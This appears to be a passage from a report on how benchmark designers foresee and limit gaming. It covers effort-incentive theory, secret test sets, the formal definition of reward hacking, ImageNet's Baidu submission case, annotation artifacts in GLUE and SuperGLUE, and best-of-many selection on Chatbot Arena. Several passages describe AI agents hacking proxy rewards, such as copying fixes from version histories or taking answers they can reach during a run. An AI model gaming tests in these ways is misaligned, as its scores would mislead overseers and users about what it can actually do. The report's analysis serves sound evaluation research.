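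A designer can predict this kind of neglect by listing what users want from a model and crossing out what the test measures. The designer doesn't set anyone's pay, but does affect how strong the incentive to raise the score is. A leaderboard that ranks models to a tenth of a point creates a stronger incentive than a report that sorts them into three broad bands. The single headline number that the Center for AI Safety recommends probably increases the neglect of whatever it omits.

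### Two points for real work, three for preparation

Test preparation sometimes raises a score more than real improvement does for the same effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show that a designer can sometimes still get people to work on real improvement.

Suppose an hour spent teaching a model to repair code adds 2 points to its Mend score, and an hour spent drilling it on the peculiarities of Mend's checks adds 3. A developer with ten hours can gain 20 points from teaching or 30 from drilling, so it chooses drilling. Now suppose another group releases Patch, a second test of the same skill with different peculiarities. An hour of teaching adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of drilling still adds 3 points to only one.

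| How the developer spends ten hours | Mend | Patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Preparation for Mend | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Five hours' preparation for each | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If buyers look at the average of the two scores, the developer does best by improving the model, even though preparing for either test would raise that test's score faster. This also holds when the tests are weighted unequally, as long as each carries more than a third of the total weight.

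Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on how much bad effort it takes to replace a given amount of good effort. To match the effect of one hour's real work on both tests, the developer above needs 40 minutes of preparation for Mend and another 40 for Patch, and this total of 80 minutes is longer than the real work takes. If preparation added 5 points an hour, the developer would need only 48 minutes and could spend the remaining 12 raising its scores further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no scoring rule will make the developer spend its time on real work, provided that a higher score on either test never lowers the overall score. They also prove that when some rule of this kind does work, a weighted sum of the scores works too, and that a computer can find suitable weights efficiently, so designers don't need more complicated formulas for this purpose.

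A third test would fix the 5-point case if its weaknesses differed from those of the other two, because matching an hour's real work would then take 72 minutes of preparation. But if the same 40 minutes of preparation raised both Mend and Patch by 2 points, adding Patch would achieve nothing. This could easily happen if both groups left version histories in their folders.

Adding tests is also impractical against an exploit that takes very little effort, so it is better to remove the exploit. If an hour's work on an exploit added 100 points to one test, the designers would need at least 50 tests with unrelated weaknesses before an hour of real work raised the overall score as much.

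The model assumes that the designer knows how much each kind of effort adds to each score, and that the developer always makes the best choice. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully understand the rule that judges them. The assumption about the designer's knowledge is the more difficult one for AI, but the designer can make a rough estimate before release. The Mend group could ask one colleague to spend a day improving a model's coding and another to spend a day raising its score by any other means, and compare the results. The estimate would soon be out of date, because a more capable agent may find in minutes an exploit that took the colleague all day.

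### Hiding which tasks will count

A designer might instead keep the tasks secret, so that nobody knows what to prepare for. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people don't generally regard secrecy as a robust solution, because published decisions gradually reveal how the evaluation works and insiders gain an advantage over outsiders. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model how much secrecy can achieve and how quickly it wears off. They are concerned with developers who really do improve a model on the tested tasks and neglect everything else. They describe a game with three steps:

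1. The evaluator publishes the scoring rule and the method for picking tasks, which may involve chance.
2. The developer sees both and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator picks the tasks and posts the score.

The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants good average performance over all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by importance. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know of others.

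If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer optimises for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any incomplete list, the resulting model serves some set of social needs less well than another model would. This is a worst-case result, and a well-chosen list might still work very well in practice.

If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer's best plan is to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. This can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. For example, a developer with its own private safety tests may work on them because it can't rule out that the evaluator has something similar.

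Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting model falls short of the best possible one by at most 4 × B × TV. B is the largest gap between any two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' real importance. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1 and TV is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.4. Since no shortfall can exceed B, the guarantee is useless once TV reaches 0.25. Random testing therefore has a useful guarantee only when the developer has a fairly good idea of what society needs and believes that the evaluator does too.

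A score based on one random task is also far too noisy for a leaderboard. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance to roughly σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, but the developer also sees k more tasks with each draw. Truong and colleagues analyse a developer that starts with correct beliefs about what matters and then learns from the tests it sees. After t rounds, the limit on the shortfall grows to 4 × B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks in the world. The table applies both formulas to a monthly test with 10,000 possible tasks, σ = 0.5 and B = 1.

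| Tasks drawn each month | Standard deviation of the score | Limit on the shortfall after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 23 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 77 points |

These limits are upper bounds, so the real losses could be much smaller. But they show that an evaluator with a fixed set of tasks can't keep both the score steady and the test secret for long.

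The evaluator can make what the developer learned from old rounds out of date by changing the test. If user complaints or failure reports reveal gaps, the evaluator can draw more tasks that cover them. For cases where corrections are fast, Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb of about σ√(ρN) tasks a round, where ρ is the share of the test corrected each round. With the numbers above and ρ = 0.1, that is about 16 tasks. The rule gives equal weight to noise and to misdirected effort, so a designer who cares more about one of them should choose a different number.

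Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation built on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. From the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills and how far each question draws on them. In a pool of 400 questions, a simulated evaluator knew only the 90 that didn't require four of the skills. A simulated developer divided a fixed capacity among all eight. When the evaluator published its questions, the developer neglected the four hidden skills, however many questions the evaluator used. Under random testing, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice questions came close to the best result for society. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the misdirected effort grew, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more questions. With corrections of 10% or 20% a round, it rose and then fell. The worst results came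 from revealing many questions and updating slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

Only the map of skills came from real data. Nobody observed a company changing its plans because a test was random, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure. They also model every score as real ability, which leaves out reward hacking. If Mend's secret bugs come with their version histories, a model can copy the fixes to those bugs too. Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to check, which matters again when a designer decides how to disclose an exploit. A designer can still publish the rubric, including the penalty for a wrong answer, while hiding the questions.

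### Why no useful proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate whether a designer could find a score that nobody can game. They compare a proxy, the reward that an agent tries to raise, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The two rewards are "hackable" if the agent could raise the proxy and lower the true reward by switching from one policy (its rule for choosing actions) to another.

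Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe if the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because raising the proxy reward then never reduces the number of clean rooms.

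This safety disappears once the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, the proxy is 0.9 and the owner gets 1.9 clean rooms. If the robot switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the owner gets one clean room.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward. If the agent can choose only from a finite list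 of policies, there is always an imperfect proxy that is neither hackable nor useless, but finding it requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies on the list.

It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that designers release only tests that nobody could game. However, a proxy can be hackable in the theorem's sense and still pose little practical risk. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no real agent would come across them. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition even counts a policy that has a low proxy reward but very good real effects. They note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score would give it no credit for that.

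*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must track the true reward reasonably well under some ordinary "base" policy, and reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy does worse by the true reward than the base policy. Suppose a model can repair half of a firm's new bugs before anyone trains it on Mend. If training raises its Mend score but leaves it able to repair only 40% of the new bugs, that is reward hacking. If it can repair 55%, there is no reward hacking, even if its Mend score rose by far more than 5 points. To check for reward hacking under this definition, a designer has to train a model on the test and then measure its performance in some other way.

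### What appears only under pressure

A careful designer can predict guessing from the scoring rule, and can predict neglect of whatever the test omits by listing the omissions. The average gain from submitting the best of many versions, which became important on Chatbot Arena, follows from the size of the test and the number of versions. Predicting ordinary test preparation takes a small experiment. If an agent can reach the answers during a run, the designer should expect some agents to take them. In all these cases, designers have a poor excuse if they say the behaviour was unforeseeable.

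The particular exploit is much harder to predict. Skalse and colleagues mention an artificial evolution experiment in which a circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation. In another case, researchers improved the training of a simulated running animal called Half-Cheetah, and it began to cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulator. Many people had used that simulator without seeing this, because their training methods weren't good enough to find it.

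Hacking can also appear suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for some time, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who had stopped the trial before the collapse would have concluded from good data that the score was safe. Imperfect scores do not always lead to hacking, however. In one study they cite, researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

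A trial that finds no gaming before release is therefore evidence only about models and training runs roughly as strong as those in the trial. Designers can test harder in advance, for example by paying people to break the evaluation or by having AI agents search it for exploits, as recent security audits do. But most of the pressure to raise scores comes after release, when developers with far more computing power start to care about the results. Designers can foresee this, so they have good reason to plan further checks and a possible new version before they publish the first one.

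## What did the designers of ImageNet and GLUE foresee, and what did they miss?

ImageNet tests whether models can recognise objects in photographs, and GLUE tests whether they can understand English sentences. The designers of both expected developers to tune models to the test, so they kept the answers secret and limited submissions. On ImageNet, at least, reusing the test for years did less damage than many people feared. More of the trouble came from the data, because the people who labelled the photographs and wrote the sentences left patterns that a model could learn instead of the skill being tested.

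### ImageNet's rules

From 2010, the makers of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs, ran a yearly competition on part of it. In the main task, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a model has to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph shows. From 2012, developers received about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 more for checking their progress (the "validation set"). The organisers published another 100,000 photographs as the test but withheld their labels.

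In the ImageNet challenge, a model could give five answers for each photograph, and it scored if any of them matched the label. The organisers used this "top-5" rule because each photograph had only one label, not to prevent gaming. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. A photograph of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry", and nothing in the image would show which fruit to name. The organisers also tried counting only the first answer, and tried penalising a mistake less when the answer was a close relative of the right one. All three methods ranked the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 rule.

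The ImageNet organisers guarded against gaming by keeping the test labels secret and limiting submissions. They thought that publishing the labels would leave too much room for overfitting. Keeping the photographs secret too would have meant running every developer's software themselves, which was impractical with so many photographs, so they asked developers to upload their answers for scoring. After each competition, a server kept scoring entries all year, but a team could submit only twice a week, to discourage it from adjusting its model to the test. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that in practice they had "never had a problem with researchers abusing the system".

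ImageNet's designers had also considered that a model might learn an object's usual surroundings instead of the object itself, for example by recognising a boat from the water around it. In 2011 they added a task in which the model also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned what the object looks like. This task was scored separately, so a model could still do well in the main competition with help from the background.

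### The Baidu case

A team at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, evaded the weekly submission limit by using many accounts. According to ImageNet's (2015) notice of 2 June, the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. A team that kept to the rule could have made about 48 in that period. AIwire (2015) reports that on 11 May Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, below Google's 4.8%, Microsoft's 4.94% and a human error rate of 5.1%. Because the leading companies all had error rates of around 5%, as The Register (2015) observed, a fraction of a percentage point decided who held the record.

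The organisers said extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar models, which they thought gave a "small but potentially significant" gain. They said the team could also use the test scores to decide which ideas to develop further.

On a test of 100,000 photographs, the score of a model with a true error rate of 4.6% varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good models would beat its true error rate by about 0.18 points on average, if their errors were independent. That is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. But slightly different versions of one model mostly fail on the same photographs, so the real gain from luck was probably much smaller. By the same calculation, the luckiest of the 48 permitted submissions would have gained about 0.15 points, so limiting submissions reduces the gain from luck surprisingly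 little. Using a larger test reduces it much more. The limit matters more for preventing teams from using extra scores to guide their research, though nobody outside Baidu could say how much the team had done this.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to submit to the server or the competition for 12 months. Ren Wu, writing for the team, apologised for "this mistake" and said the team had added a note to its paper.

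Most of the blame belongs to the Baidu team, since the server's page stated the submission limit. The organisers had foreseen the motive for evading the limit but not the use of several accounts to do it, although a limit on each team depends on knowing which accounts belong to which team. Checking new accounts, or setting an alert for bursts of submissions, would probably have taken little work. The organisers had less reason to look for abuse when they had never seen any, but the stakes had risen, and they remarked in their first notice, ImageNet (2015), that new results often drew attention from industry and the popular press. That notice also suggests that somebody else alerted them. After that they were admirably prompt. They noticed the irregularities on 14 May, contacted the team on 17 May, told the public on 19 May and published the details two weeks later.

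### Had years of reuse spoiled the test?

If researchers choose methods by their scores on the same photographs for a decade, those scores may no longer show how well the methods work on new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by repeating the process used to build ImageNet's validation set to make a new test set. They chose the validation set because most papers had developed and tested their models on it. Its labels were public, so the original test set's secret labels and submission limit had not protected most published scores from this problem.

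Recht and colleagues took photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates, with instructions based on the original ones, and asked them to select those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The grids also included photographs from the old validation set, so that Recht and colleagues could measure how often workers selected those and choose 10,000 new ones with similar selection rates. Finally, they removed any with incorrect labels.

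Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points when only its first answer counted. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain a difference of about one point. Under the top-5 rule, the best model's accuracy fell by 6 points, equivalent to about five years of progress.

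This looks like the damage that reuse should do, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Across all the models, a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model with 70% on the old photographs gets 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%, so the better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, later models' lead over older ones should have shrunk on the new photographs, because the later models came after more years of tuning. The number in front of "old accuracy" should then have been below 1. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller and even more heavily used image test, where the number was 1.69.

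Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. To test for that, they would have needed photographs from the original collection that the designers had kept hidden for several years, and they knew of none.

Their explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. To see how much the selection matters, they built two more test sets from the same candidates, using only photographs that more workers had selected.

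| How they chose the new photographs | Average share of workers who selected each one | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old set, category by category | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The old set's average share was 71%. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. Nearly all the study's convolutional networks from after AlexNet had scores within a range no wider than that. A different threshold for the workers' votes in 2010 could therefore have changed the scores as much as years of research did. This undermines claims that a model had beaten people because its error was below 5.1%, but it leaves ImageNet's comparisons between models largely intact.

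A stable ranking also doesn't show what the models have learned. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture where people rely on shape. The networks tended to classify a cat with the skin of an elephant as an elephant. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's validation photographs and found that recent models had improved much less when measured by these labels than by the old ones. Part of the apparent progress had come from learning the quirks of the original labelling procedure. Recht and colleagues had reused that procedure, so their new test set would not have exposed this.

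By 2010, researchers already suspected that image collections were biased, and the box-drawing task shows that ImageNet's designers had this kind of problem in mind. They could hardly have foreseen a preference for texture in networks that did not yet dominate the field, or known how strongly the workers' votes would affect scores. The most reasonable criticism is that they set aside no sealed second test, which would have cost little in a project of this size and could have shown whether reusing the first test had affected scores. ImageNet remains in use, and *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations, lists ImageNet's purposes as research and choosing between models.

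### GLUE's precautions

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, to encourage models that could handle many kinds of language task. It combines nine existing tests of English, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The headline score is the average across these tests.

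Like ImageNet's organisers, GLUE's designers scored answers on their own server. They used unpublished labels for four of the tests. To prevent overfitting to the secret labels, they limited submissions to two a day, which was seven times ImageNet's limit.

Four of GLUE's nine tasks involve natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In the largest of them, MultiNLI, the premise can entail the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" but leaves open whether the dogs are chasing a stick.

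GLUE's designers added a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples that experts built by hand to cover particular difficulties, such as double negation. They knew that crowdsourced data often contains clues that let a model succeed without doing the task, so they checked the diagnostic set for such clues by training simple classifiers to guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. These got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to chance for three options. But the diagnostic set did not count towards the headline score. Wang and colleagues wanted it for analysing errors, and warned that results on hand-picked examples would not reflect a model's general performance.

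### The trap in WNLI

One of the inference tasks, WNLI, is based on a test of common sense in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Suppose a passage says that Mark lied to Pete about his life, and that "he" should have been more truthful. GLUE's designers replaced the pronoun with each name in turn to make two sentences. The passage entails "Mark should have been more truthful" but not "Pete should have been more truthful".

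Sometimes one of the two versions was among the 634 training examples and the other was in the development set, which developers use to check their progress. A model that memorised the training examples would link the passage with "entailed" and then get the other version wrong, so it could score far below chance. Wang and colleagues disclosed this accidental flaw in the original paper, calling it a "data quirk".

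About 65% of the answers in WNLI's secret test set were "not entailed", so a system that gave that answer every time scored 65.1%. None of the designers' own baseline models did better, so the designers submitted the constant answer in place of the models' predictions. Many developers followed their example. In this report's terms, this was gaming, though mild and open.

Some researchers concluded that the WNLI task was broken. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) showed that people scored 95.9% on it, so it was solvable. By July 2019, other researchers had raised the best machine score to 90.4% by generating extra training examples. Although WNLI has only 146 test examples, it counts for a ninth of the GLUE average, so going from 65.1% to 90.4% adds about 2.8 points to a model's GLUE score.

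### Fifteen months to the human baseline

GLUE appeared in April 2018, with a best score of 70.0. In May 2019, when the leading model scored 83.9, Nangia and Bowman published a human baseline of 87.1. By early July, the best score was 88.4 (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019, *SuperGLUE*). Models had passed the human baseline about fifteen months after GLUE's release and within weeks of the baseline's publication.

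Nangia and Bowman warned that their estimate of human performance was conservative. Their annotators were not experts, and learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. BERT had 364,000 training examples for the task of spotting equivalent questions, and it beat people by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official answers, so part of BERT's lead probably came from learning how this dataset defined "equivalent". When they gave BERT only 1,000 examples, it scored below people. On GLUE as a whole, people led BERT by 6.6 points, and the lead grew to 10.2 points on test items where all five annotators agreed.

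Models still did much worse than people on GLUE's diagnostic set. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model result by July 2019 was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

GLUE's six designers and two others had already prepared a successor, SuperGLUE. They asked researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and chose eight tasks that people could do and BERT could not yet do well. SuperGLUE kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and rebuilt WNLI so that the training, validation and test data shared no sentences. It included human baselines from the start, and these averaged 89.8, compared with 71.5 for the best baseline model.

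The designers also tightened the rules. They allowed at most six submissions a month, and banned systems from using the unlabelled test questions during development or sharing information between test questions. One task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its answers came from public dictionaries, so the designers banned the marked-up dictionary data too.

Wang and colleagues anticipated one exploit particularly well. SuperGLUE includes a supplementary test of gender bias, which measures how often a model gives the same answer when a pronoun changes from "he" to "she". A model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score, so they warned that the score means nothing without high accuracy. Their BERT baseline scored 97.8% for consistency but only 51.7% for accuracy, about the same as guessing.

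### The clues in the sentences

SuperGLUE's new rules did not address clues in the sentences themselves. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had examined MultiNLI and an older dataset, SNLI. In both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each possible answer. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%.

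The workers had been saving effort. To contradict a sentence, they often added "not" or "nobody". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. To write something that must be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's guidelines may have encouraged this, since their example mentioned "animals", "outdoors" and dogs running "to catch a stick".

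Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The table shows the accuracy of three strong models of the time on the MultiNLI test set drawn from the same kinds of text as the training data.

| Model | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
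| DIIN | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The models were still well above chance on the hard examples, so they had learned something beyond the clues. Some easy examples may also be easy for good reasons, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. But the overall scores clearly overstated how well models could reason from one sentence to another. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), other researchers found the same problem in six of ten inference datasets, where models that saw only the hypothesis could do better than always guessing the most common answer.

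Another shortcut uses both sentences. If a hypothesis uses only words from the premise, guessing "entailed" is usually right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 such pairs in MultiNLI's training data where this guess was right and 261 where it was wrong, a success rate of about 89%. The shortcut fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

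McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to catch models that rely on this shortcut or on two narrower versions of it. In the first, a model assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. In the second, it assumes that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. For each of the three shortcuts, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. A model that understood the sentences should do well on both kinds of template. The researchers chose plausible sentences and familiar verbs so that a model could not fail just because the wording was strange.

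Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, all scored well on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right where the shortcuts worked, but where the shortcuts failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on word order, but got 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

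HANS consists of artificial sentences chosen to expose the shortcuts, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on ordinary text. Adding similar examples to the training data made the failures less severe. This suggests that the models could learn better rules, but that training on MultiNLI did too little to favour those rules over the shortcuts.

### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

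Samuel Bowman helped to create SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and was also among those who reported the clues in SNLI and MultiNLI. In 2021 he and George Dahl of Google argued that evaluation in much of the field was broken. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, set out four criteria for a sound benchmark:

- **Validity.** A better score should be strong evidence of greater skill at the task. The test should cover the full range of language the task involves, and contain too few clues for a model to approach human scores by any other route.
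- **Reliable labels.** Designers should remove mistakes and handle real disagreement properly. Does eating a burrito entail eating a sandwich? If people disagree, a model can beat any one person by learning which answer most people give.
- **Statistical power.** The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters. As models improve, this gets harder: distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as distinguishing 80% from 81%.
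- **No reward for bias.** Of two otherwise equal models, the one with less harmful social bias should score higher.

In 2021, Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for language benchmarks: validity, reliable annotation, statistical power, and disincentives for biased models. They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four, and they knew of no simple test for validity. GLUE falls short on validity, as HANS and the hypothesis-only results show. WNLI, one of its tasks, falls short on statistical power, because with 146 examples a score of 90% has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from chance alone.

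Bowman and Dahl also criticised the popular remedy of building a test only from examples that a current model gets wrong. A new model can then do well by making different mistakes from the old one, rather than fewer, and the test may leave out important skills that the old model had. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a benchmark of this general type, did make it much harder to guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. But in the later rounds of data collection, a strong model that read both the premise and the hypothesis did little better than one that read only the hypothesis. A low score on such a test shows that the test is hard, but is weaker evidence of which skills the model lacks.

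By 2021, models had effectively saturated both GLUE and SuperGLUE, according to Bowman and Dahl, so neither is now much use for comparing leading models.

### What GLUE's designers could have known

On the four tests of contribution, foreseeability, prevention and role, GLUE's designers do worse than ImageNet's, mainly because they knew more. The study of hypothesis-only clues appeared in March 2018, a month before GLUE, and Bowman and Omer Levy worked on both. Gururangan and colleagues also cite an earlier warning, a 2014 study in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted the answers in another inference dataset. When GLUE's designers adapted a question-answering dataset for one of the other tasks, they removed sentence pairs with little word overlap to make overlap a less reliable clue, and they could have counted such pairs in MultiNLI too.

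Preventing the problem was harder than foreseeing it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the easy examples can create new clues. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two answers. Writing a new dataset of several hundred thousand examples would also have been far too much to ask. But the designers already had a classifier for finding hypothesis-only clues, and had used it on the diagnostic set. They could have applied it to MultiNLI's test set and published the score on the hard examples beside the overall score. That would have taken a few days at most and shown readers how much the clues inflated the results.

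GLUE's designers set out to influence what other researchers worked on, and they presented the benchmark as a measure of general ability. Both facts strengthen the case for holding them responsible for the behaviours their metric induced. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), this framing implied that success on the chosen tasks was progress towards language understanding as a whole, and the field came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress. The designers did require every entrant to submit answers to the diagnostic set, and they showed the results, including the weakness these revealed, alongside the leaderboard. However, the ranking used only the average task score.

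GLUE's designers were much better at maintaining the benchmark once it was in use. When they found a flaw that made an early version of one task easier than intended, they released a corrected version. They measured human performance when the result could still have reflected badly on them, and they had a successor ready by the time models surpassed human performance. Few designers have monitored their own test so closely, and much of the best evidence against GLUE comes from people who helped build it.

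## How did Chatbot Arena's rules affect what developers submitted?

GLUE's designers could do little about the benchmark's sentences once developers had them. Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions, and its designers also run it, so they can change its entry rules and scoring at any time. Their rules let a developer test many unreleased models on the site and publish only the score of the one it released. A few large companies did this extensively.

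### From votes to a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. Visitors vote for one of two unnamed models or declare a tie, and they had cast about 3 million votes by April 2025.

Simply counting wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Since December 2023, Arena has therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a score, R, and looks for the scores that best fit all the votes at once. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is:

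P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the votes between them. With a lead of only 20 points, A should win 53%.

The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and that the questions stay much the same over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules broke these assumptions. They also calculate that, against evenly matched opponents, a model with n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

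### Choosing the luckiest version

If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each gets about 1,200 votes, enough for a standard error of 10 points, the best of the ten will on average score about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, the excess rises to about 20 points. A visitor would hardly notice a real difference of 20 points between two models, but on a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places.

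These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. That assumption is more reasonable on Arena, where each version gets its own questions and voters, than on ImageNet, where every version faced the same photographs. But the versions on Arena still share some errors. For example, if the score of a frequent opponent is wrong, the scores of all ten versions move up or down together, and the developer gains nothing from that error by picking the highest. If shared errors made up half the variance, the gains would fall to about 11 and 14 points.

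The excess also shrinks if people keep voting after release, because the developer did not use the new votes to choose the model. The table shows the average excess when the operator adds new votes to the old ones.

| Versions tested | At the moment of choice | After 1,200 new votes | After 10,800 new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points | 2 points |

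If the operator discards the old votes and starts again, the average excess is zero.

In practice, the versions will differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, on top of the 10 points of noise, the top scorer of ten will come out about 34 points above the average version. About 28 of those points will reflect a real difference that would hold up with new voters. A rival that enters a single version can't select the best of several. Much of the argument between Arena's critics and its operators is about whether those 28 points are an unfair advantage or just the result of a developer finding its best model.

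### What the audit found

Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. The researchers assembled records of about 2 million battles, Arena's term for paired comparisons, and examined 243 models from 42 providers.

Arena's public data leaves out unreleased models, so the researchers wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. Arena discards votes after a model reveals its identity, so these questions should not have affected the ranking. On the main leaderboard, 27 unreleased models gave Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, as their developer. Ten gave Google and seven gave Amazon, and the researchers found none from a university. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate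 because models sometimes misidentify their developer (some of Arena's own experimental systems called themselves ChatGPT).

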